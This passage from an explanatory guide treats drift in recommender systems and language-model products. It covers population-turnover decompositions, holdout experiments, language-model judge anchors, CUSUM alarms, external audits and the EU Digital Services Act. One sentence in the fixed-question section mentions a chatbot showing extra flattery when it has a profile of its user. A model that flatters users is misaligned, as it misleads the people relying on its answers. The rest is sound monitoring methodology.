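(S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the stayers' averages at the start and the end. E₂ is the newcomers' average, and *e* is their share of the total at the end. X₁ is the leavers' average, and *x* is their share at the start.

In the version with 200 people, the 180 who stayed average 44.4% in both years. Newcomers raise the overall average by 0.1 × (90 − 44.4), or about 4.6 points, and the loss of the leavers raises it by 0.1 × (44.4 − 0), or about 4.4. If the average for those who stayed had changed, the Price equation could split that change into changed behaviour and some people growing more than others.

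How much of the change is attributed to newcomers depends on whom they are compared with. Foster and colleagues' method compares them with the average for all posters at the start. Suppose the share of angry posts rises from 40% to 50% for every existing poster, and newcomers who also write 50% angry posts replace a fifth of them. By that method the newcomers contribute 0.2 × (50 − 40), or 2 of the 10 points, even though the average would have reached 50% without them. By Melitz and Polanec's method they contribute nothing.

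The choice can even reverse the sign. Melitz and Polanec applied both methods to labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000. The figures are in points on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of growth | Foster and colleagues' method | Melitz and Polanec's method |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms | 34.47 | 44.90 |
| New firms | 9.90 | −2.25 |
| Firms that closed | 5.96 | 7.68 |
| Total | 50.33 | 50.33 |

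New firms were less productive than surviving firms in 2000, but more productive than the average firm had been in 1995. The second method is more useful to an operator asking whether newcomers made the platform angrier, because it compares the platform with and without them. It would still count any anger that existing users had picked up from the newcomers as adaptation.

The share of change attributed to entry and exit also depends on the length of the period. Foster and colleagues cite findings that openings and closures accounted for 15% to 20% of the jobs created and lost in manufacturing over one year, but about 40% over five years. A long interval can also make adaptation look like entry. If someone joins in February with 40% angry posts and reaches 60% by December, a yearly comparison shows only a newcomer at 60%. Adding up monthly comparisons would show the 20-point rise as adaptation.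 On Twitter, newer users responded most to likes, so a yearly comparison could miss much of what they learned.

### Why surviving accounts mislead

To make the split, an operator needs records of everyone who was active at either date, including people who have since left. For each person, it needs a stable identifier, the trait at each date they were active, and how much they posted.

It is easier to look back through the history of accounts that exist today. In the example with 200 people, an analyst who did this for long-standing accounts would find 44.4% angry posts in both years and report that nothing had changed. This is survivor bias, drawing conclusions about a whole population from those who remained.

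Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, measured this bias in a Reddit community, using posts and comments from late 2015 to early 2021. They divided the data into 27 periods and found that 70.5% of users appeared in only one. Users who returned for the next period took a side on Brexit more often than active users in general (54% against 42%), but expressed it slightly less strongly, mainly because of how much they posted. Someone who writes a single partisan comment gets the most extreme possible score, and most people who posted once never came back. After adjusting for activity, the researchers found no significant link between strength of opinion and returning. The scores come from software that often misjudged people's stance, but the 70.5% figure is a count of who posted when.

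Averaging over whoever is still active causes a different error. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) examined Reddit data from 2007 to 2014 and found that users who had been there longer posted more each month. This was because less active users had left, and those who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning. The average made it look as if people became more active with time.

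Even complete records can be misleading. Reddit labels everything from deleted accounts with the same name, so Barbosa and colleagues noticed one "author" with millions of comments. People also open second accounts. Someone who posts calmly from one account, abandons it and posts angrily from a new one would count as one departure and one arrival, although the same person has changed their behaviour. Absence can also be temporary. In the Brexit community, 28% of users who skipped a period posted again later.

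### Reddit's comments and politics

In the same Reddit data, average comment length fell by a fifth between 2007 and 2014 because each new group of users started with shorter comments and the new groups were much larger. Comments by people who had joined in 2008 grew 16% longer by 2014, and those by every later group with more than one year of data also lengthened. Departures don't explain the lengthening, because people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. From the average alone, a manager might have concluded that users were putting in less effort.

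Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, similarly separated changed behaviour from changed membership in political discussion, using 5.1 billion Reddit comments. They placed each community on a left–right scale by which other communities its members commented in. They measured polarisation as the average distance from the centre, in standard deviations, of the communities where political comments appeared. It stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to 2015, then peaked at 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the American presidential election.

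People who made their first political comment in 2016 wrote 38% of that year's political comments. Polarisation rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if these newcomers had matched the 2015 average, so their extra polarisation accounts for 54% of the rise (1 − 1/2.17). But this calculation, like Foster and colleagues' method, compares newcomers with the previous year's average. The other users wrote 62% of the comments and contributed the remaining 46% of the rise, so their own average must have risen about 74% as much as the overall average (0.46/0.62), and polarisation would still have risen by that amount without any newcomers.

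Part of that 74% could be selection, if the more partisan existing users commented more. Few individuals moved far. The share whose average shifted outwards by at least one standard deviation over 12 months peaked at 11.3%, compared with between 1.9% and 3.3% before 2016. This figure would miss smaller shifts by many people. The split also depends on how newcomers are defined. Someone who had discussed football on Reddit for years and turned to politics in 2016 counts as a new member of the political discussion, although for Reddit as a whole this is a change in behaviour.

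### Chatbot users

Two studies of chatbots reached opposite conclusions. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individuals changed little; the complexity of their messages, for example, rose by 6% to 10%. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, which they attribute to new users who differed from earlier ones. To find people's first conversations, they excluded anyone who used Copilot in the first three months of the year. Their sample therefore began with only newcomers, and some of the population-wide trend may come from heavy users accumulating in it.

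The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise mainly to changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time, rather than to different people joining. Work messages more than tripled over the year, but their share fell because other uses grew faster.

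The difference between the two services may be real, but a change within a group is weaker evidence of adaptation than a change within individuals. The ChatGPT figures exclude business plans, closed or banned accounts and deleted conversations. If a company buys its staff a business plan and they stop using their personal accounts for work, the measured share of work use in their group falls, even though they use ChatGPT as before.

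### A century of novels

The fullest analysis of this kind is *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025), which extended the Price equation to include arrivals and departures and applied it to 200 topics in English-language novels published between 1850 and 1940. On average, authors changing their subjects accounted for 43% of the combined size of the three effects, new authors for 38.4% and authors who stopped publishing for 18.5%. War stories surged around the First World War mainly because established authors took up the subject, whereas stories of the American frontier rose and fell with one generation of writers.

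New authors had a larger effect than departing ones because most writers start at a similar age but stop at very different ages. In simulations where all careers were equally long, the two effects were about the same size.

These percentages are rough. Sobchuk and Beheim compared new authors with the previous period's average, which can attribute to the newcomers a change that everyone was making. On the other hand, they excluded anyone who had published in only one five-year period, which was more than half of all authors, so they may have underestimated turnover.

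An earlier study by Beheim found that turnover contributed very little to the spread of a popular opening move in the board game Go. Established players adopted it themselves, perhaps because they quickly learned what worked by losing games. Sobchuk and Beheim predict that likes and view counters make online writers adapt faster than novelists did. But people can adapt only if they stay, and most of the Brexit community's users posted in just one period.

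### What the split says about causes

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes the Price equation as a mathematical identity, which makes it true by definition, and notes that some critics dismiss it as a truism. Gardner defends it as a precise definition of selection, but agrees that it doesn't predict what will happen. The equation also can't show that an algorithm caused either part of a change.

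For example, Reddit became more polarised in 2016, even though the site had very little personalised ranking. The rise in polarisation coincided with the election and came entirely from right-wing communities. It would have looked the same if a new recommender had caused it.

Adaptation and selection can also cause each other. If a ranking change makes some people angrier, and calm people leave to avoid them, the departures count as selection, but they would not have happened without the adaptation.

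An operator could identify the ranking's effect by running the kind of experiment suggested for X, which randomises posters instead of readers, and separating selection from adaptation in each group. Suppose the group under the new ranking shows 4 points of selection and 5 of adaptation, and the other group shows 3 and 1. The new ranking would then have caused 1 point of selection and 4 of adaptation, if the groups didn't influence each other. The experiment would still miss any effect on who joins, because people decide to sign up before the operator can assign them to a group.

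## Monitoring a live system for drift

An operator that suspects its ranking is changing what people write can test this with an experiment, but it needs continuous measurement to notice drift that nobody suspects. Each method below keeps something fixed for comparison, such as a group of users or a set of questions, and misses certain kinds of change.

### A holdout that skips every launch

In the example of 200 small launches, each launch lowered the unmeasured value by 0.05%, and the survey in each test had a standard error of 0.2%. Suppose the operator had also kept a random group of users, as large as a test group, on the original version throughout. Comparing this holdout at the end with an equal group on the latest version would also have a standard error of 0.2%, but the difference would be 9.5%, or about 47 standard errors, compared with a quarter of one for a single launch. The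 comparison would detect the loss four times out of five after only 12 launches, when it reaches 0.6%.

Combining the 200 test results would also reveal the loss, but the total would have a standard error of 2.8%. The holdout requires only one comparison, so errors don't accumulate across tests and the holdout group can be small. If it had a hundredth as many users as a test group and were compared with everybody else, the standard error would be about 1.4%, and the loss would be nearly seven times that. The holdout also measures slow effects and interactions between launches, which short, separate tests miss.

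The main drawback for users in the holdout is that they miss the improvements too. By the end, everyone else scores 22% higher on the target metric, so holding out 1% of users lowers the operator's overall metric by about 0.2%. Engineers also have to keep the old version working and secure. Sigerson and colleagues report that, because of this burden, platforms typically reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. That policy is poor for detecting drift, because drift can come entirely from unimportant changes.

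*SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing new features at LinkedIn, warns that most long holdouts end "without any learning" and recommends starting one only with a clear objective. For drift, the operator could write down in advance which values it will measure, how often, and how large a loss would make it act.

A single holdout shows the total loss but not when it happened, so it helps to start a new one every quarter. If users still on January's version are 3% more satisfied than everyone else, and those on April's version only 0.5% more, most of the loss came from launches between January and April.

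Choosing training data for the old version is harder. If a music service freezes its old recommender, the recommender never learns about new songs, and the holdout group's recommendations get worse for reasons unrelated to the launches. If the service retrains it on everyone's data, it learns from behaviour that the launches produced, so the holdout drifts too. Training it only on the holdout group's data avoids both problems, but a small group may not supply enough data for a good recommender.

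### Changes that reach both groups

A holdout, like the experiments on readers' feeds, can't detect changes in what suppliers offer, because both groups see those changes. To measure the system's effect on suppliers, the operator has to randomise suppliers or whole markets.

Randomising suppliers alone can mislead, because they compete for the same customers. Suppose a holiday site has 1,000 rooms and 100 guests, and gives half the rooms better photographs. Those rooms get 60 bookings and the others 40, an apparent gain of 50%. But giving every room better photographs would not increase total bookings, because there would still be only 100 guests. Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, show that randomising customers gives the right answer when customers are very scarce, and randomising listings does when listings are very scarce. Each design is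 biased in the opposite case.

A more thorough design splits both creators and viewers. The operator assigns, say, 10% of each to one submarket and another 10% of each to a second, and viewers see posts only from creators in their own submarket. If a ranking rule makes creators more provocative, the change affects only the submarket with that rule.

This design can itself reduce viewing time, an effect that Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in *The Price of Isolation*. They gave every group the same ranking, so any difference came from the isolation. With 10% of viewers in each group, reducing the creators available to them from 70% to 10% cut viewing time on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a group with 2% of creators and viewers, the loss was 29.8%. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

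Viewers lose because the best of a few videos is usually worse than the best of many. If excellent matches are rare but extremely good, keeping a fraction *p* of creators reduces the quality of the best match by about

1 − p^(1/α)

where a larger α means that outstanding matches are less extreme. With an α of 15 and a tenth of the creators, the loss is about 14%. The platform's size does not appear in the formula, so in this case even a huge platform can't avoid the loss. Two equally thinned submarkets still make a fair comparison, but they represent a platform with less choice than the real one. For drift, the isolation would also have to last for months, because creators need time to adapt.

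Randomising whole cities avoids thinning the catalogue if people mostly deal with others nearby, but it leaves few units to compare. Suppose an operator uses a new ranking in ten cities and the old one in ten others, and the change in the share of angry posts has a standard deviation of 2 points across cities. The standard error of the comparison is 0.9 points, so the operator could reliably detect only an effect of about 2.5 points or more, even with millions of users. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) describes the same trade-off, and adds that some platforms switch a whole market between versions at intervals. Frequent switching would not detect slow drift, because suppliers would have no time to respond to either version.

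Unlike cities, online communities rarely have clear borders. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that a network is difficult to divide into groups, and that different divisions can give different results.

### Questions that stay the same

Keeping the questions fixed instead of the users takes fewer resources. OpenAI could have asked every version of ChatGPT the same 400 questions about bad plans. If a later version endorsed more of the plans, a change in what users ask couldn't be the reason. But a fixed set of questions misses problems that arise only in new kinds of conversation, such as the extra flattery when a model has a profile of its user. Developers also have to keep the questions out of the training data.

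Repeated surveys can measure things a test set leaves out, such as users' trust. Every month, an operator can ask a new random sample of people whether they trust what they see, and ask a fixed panel the same question. The new samples show how the average is changing, and the panel shows whether individuals are changing, which helps to separate adaptation from selection. Both should include people who have stopped using the service.

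For some systems, the best fixed reference is a direct test of the user's abilities. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulates an automated tutor that chooses exercises based on its estimate of each learner's ability. Two groups of learners began with equal ability, but the grader more often marked correct answers from one group as wrong, as might happen to people writing in a second language. The tutor gave that group easier exercises. They did well on these, which seemed to confirm the low estimate, and over time they learned less. Success rates would not have revealed the problem, because the tutor adjusted the difficulty to keep them steady. Periodically re-testing what learners could do closed the gap in the simulation, but ordinary random variation in the exercises did not. The researchers have not yet tried this with real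 learners.

### Has the system changed, or its judge?

Many companies now use one language model to score another's answers. If the average score falls, the product may have got worse, or the provider of the judging model may have updated it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes telling the two apart with anchor items, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores them. A change in the product can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

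Suppose the average score for live answers falls from 0.80 to 0.74. If the judge's average score for the anchor items is still 0.72, as it was at the start, the product has probably got worse. If the anchor average has fallen to 0.66, a stricter judge could explain the whole decline.

Li runs separate alarms on the live answers and the anchors. The change is attributed to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or if it follows the live-answer alarm within a set window of answers. In tests, Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, and the method correctly identified the change in all 60 runs. When the judge got stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 answers. However, the method attributes the change only to the judge when both alarms occur close together, so it could miss a real decline in the product during an update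 of the judge. The operator should therefore re-score a sample of recent answers with the old judge, if it is still available, or with people.

Human judges' standards can drift too. When researchers assessed the intentions of Wikipedia's newcomers, they hid the dates of the edits so that a gradual change in their own standards could not be mistaken for a change in the newcomers.

### An alarm for small, persistent changes

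Anyone who checks a stable score often enough will eventually see an alarming result. Li found that testing at the usual 5% level after every new observation gave false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses small declines. CUSUM (cumulative sum) reduces this problem by adding up small deviations over time.

Suppose 60% of users normally say they trust a news feed, and each month's survey has a standard error of 1 point. To detect a fall, the operator calculates

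Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (60 − xₜ) − 0.5)

where xₜ is the result for month *t*. The 0.5 is an allowance for small, harmless shortfalls, and the sum never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds 4.

| Month | Users who trust the feed | Shortfall minus 0.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.6% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 58.8% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 59.2% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 58.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
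| 6 | 58.9% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 58.6% | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The alarm goes off in month 8, although no single month is more than 1.96 standard errors below 60%. If trust stays at 60%, false alarms occur about once every 28 years on average. Detecting a lasting fall of one point takes about eight months, whereas testing each month separately with the same false alarm rate would take about 25.

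These figures assume that the monthly errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the operator knows the true starting level. If trust dips every December, for example, the operator has to adjust for that before using the figures.

CUSUM is not always the best choice. A close relative, the Page–Hinkley test, detected a slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of Li's runs. Li's own alarm works like a series of bets, made with imaginary money, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, however often somebody checks.

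### Change that the system causes itself

None of these alarms identifies the cause of a change. Most detectors respond to data drift as well as to changes the model causes, and some miss the model's effects completely. A detector triggered by rising errors, for example, won't detect feedback that makes outcomes easier to predict.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that looks for changes that follow the system's decisions. Suppose a lender divides applicants into two income bands. For one period it approves everyone in the first band and rejects everyone in the second, whatever its model predicts, then reverses the rule for the next period. If approval attracts more applicants of the same kind, the first band grows in the first period and the second band in the next. The effects of an outside event, such as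 a recession, are unlikely to keep reversing on the lender's schedule.

In tests on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs when the system had no influence. It also worked well on two real datasets, about loans and drinking water, with artificial feedback added. It failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and it has not yet detected self-caused drift in a live system.

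The method also works less well once a model is near a stable point, because the data have then almost stopped changing. The lender in the earlier example would still cause half of all defaults, but there would be no drift to detect, so monitoring has to start early. The greatest practical obstacle is that the operator must deliberately make some wrong decisions. A video service can show a few people the wrong videos, but a hospital can't withhold treatment to test its software. Hardt's calculation from three successive models avoids deliberate errors, but it fails when outside conditions change.

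If a model warns that a hospital patient is likely to get worse and doctors treat the patient successfully, the warning looks like a mistake. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Pirracchio and Xia, 2023) compares six monitoring procedures in simulations and finds that they behave differently. Before choosing one, a hospital has to decide whether to measure how accurate the model would be without treatment or how well patients do when doctors use it.

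Operators may eventually be able to diagnose some causes of drift without interfering with the system. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that changes with different causes leave different patterns in data, although this evidence also comes mainly from simulation.

### Testing from outside the company

People outside a company can't run its holdouts, but they can create automated accounts that follow a script. Each month, a new account might watch every dieting video to the end and skip everything else. Since the accounts always behave alike, any trend in what they receive comes from the ranking or the supply of videos. This method can't measure how many real people behave that way or how the videos affect them.

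Language models are easier to test because an outsider can send the same request again. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), models from several providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The audit ran three times over 13 months and used 248,400 requests. In every run, founders from elite universities received more money. But a year after the first run, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn another from the connection the audit used. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

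An audit can go out of date even if the bias it found persists. Facchini recommends repeating audits whenever a model changes rather than at fixed intervals, and labelling each response with the model version that produced it. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

Outsiders can also examine several companies together, which no single operator's monitoring does. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used records of how commercial models from firms including Google, Microsoft and Amazon performed on the same data from 2020 to 2022. They looked for "systemic failures", cases that every available model gets wrong.

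In one set of spoken commands, the three models had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder than others, which would explain part of the difference. Either way, switching to another of these products doesn't help a person whose commands all three get wrong.

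The study also shows how every firm can improve its own metric while the worst-served people gain little. When a model improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both other models got wrong, even though such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one comparison, Amazon's model corrected 303 errors, but none was on a case that all three models had got wrong. Each firm was right to count its update as an improvement. If an outside body published the joint failure rate each year, it would show whether the people failed by every product are benefiting too.

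### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators and researchers obtain some of the information that outside tests can't provide. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, those used each month by roughly 10% or more of the EU's population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those to health, elections and human rights. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services the rules cover.

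The duty to assess risks is the part most relevant to drift. Readers could tell whether the risks had changed if a company measured the same ones in the same way every year, but not if it changed its methods each time.

In November 2026 the European Commission used the Act to challenge TikTok's use of engagement as a target metric. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these issues, but investigators concluded that the company had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based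 recommendations.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences users state explicitly, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate and can respond before the final decision. Even if the Commission is right about the harm, any replacement for viewing time would need monitoring too.

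Access to data has been slow. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for "vetted" status, which also lets them seek non-public platform data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that applicants must show the data are necessary and proportionate for research on systemic risks. If they qualify, the regulator sends the platform a request on their behalf.

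One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, 28 October 2025. It got an answer on 19 February 2026: the application had failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to the team's account in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 but had not yet obtained any data. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with platforms that month to help launch the first requests.

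Some delay in giving researchers data is reasonable, because the data can reveal a lot about individuals. But researchers studying drift will need more than a recent sample. They should ask for records that include people who have left, the dates of major ranking changes and the results of any long holdouts.

### Who chooses the baseline

The choice of baseline can decide whether an alarm ever goes off. Suppose trust in the news feed falls by 0.1 points a month, and the operator resets the CUSUM's baseline to the current level every quarter. The true shortfall from the baseline never exceeds 0.3 points, which is within the allowance of 0.5, so the alarm will almost never go off. After five years, trust will have fallen by 6 points. With the original baseline, the shortfall would have passed the allowance within six months, and the alarm would probably have gone off within about 16 months.

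An operator can have good reasons to update a baseline. A search engine's users from 2016 are a poor standard for 2026, and the old version may have had faults that nobody wants back. The operator can keep the original baseline and report results against both. Whoever is responsible for launches should not be able to change the baseline alone, since a later starting point usually makes their record look better. When the harm falls mainly on people other than the operator, as with high petrol prices, a regulator has a stronger claim than the operator to choose the baseline.

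A drift indicator can also become a target. If managers' bonuses depend on the trust survey, they may show it only after a pleasant session or stop inviting people who complain. Even without intending to, a team that tries many versions of a survey invitation and keeps the one with the best scores will tend to select for satisfied respondents.

An operator can reduce this risk by having a separate team run the survey, varying some of the questions and keeping a few anchor items secret. Using the indicator to decide launches is often the best way to make people take it seriously, but it conflicts with these precautions. A sensible compromise is to use one measure for launches and check it against another that product teams don't see.

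### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), Meta's first four annual risk assessments all identified scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram as a risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. Meta can still contest the findings, but they show why an operator should decide in advance who will investigate an alarm, how quickly, and whether launches will stop in the meantime.

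The investigation should begin with the measurement itself, including any change in the judge or the survey. For the next step, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) recommends following the change back through the system to rule out internal causes, such as a data-processing error, before considering external ones. If the change is external and lasting, the paper suggests retraining the model. But users who have adapted to a ranking may look like an external cause, so before retraining, the operator should check whether people in the holdout have changed in the same way.

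To find the launches responsible, the operator can test removing them in groups. Removing 20 of the 200 launches would recover about 1% of the unmeasured value, which is five standard errors in an ordinary test. If one group recovers most of the loss, engineers can search within it. If all ten groups recover about 1% each, no small set of launches caused the loss, and the operator should change its launch rule. The method works only if engineers can still remove old launches without breaking newer ones.

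Operators also need to test their corrections for drift. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed a random group of users videos of celebrities encouraging them to go to sleep. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers suggest that the recommender learned from the campaign that some of these users liked celebrity videos and kept showing them more of these videos. The platform's records support this explanation. Operators should therefore keep a comparison group without the correction and continue measuring for several weeks after the correction ends.
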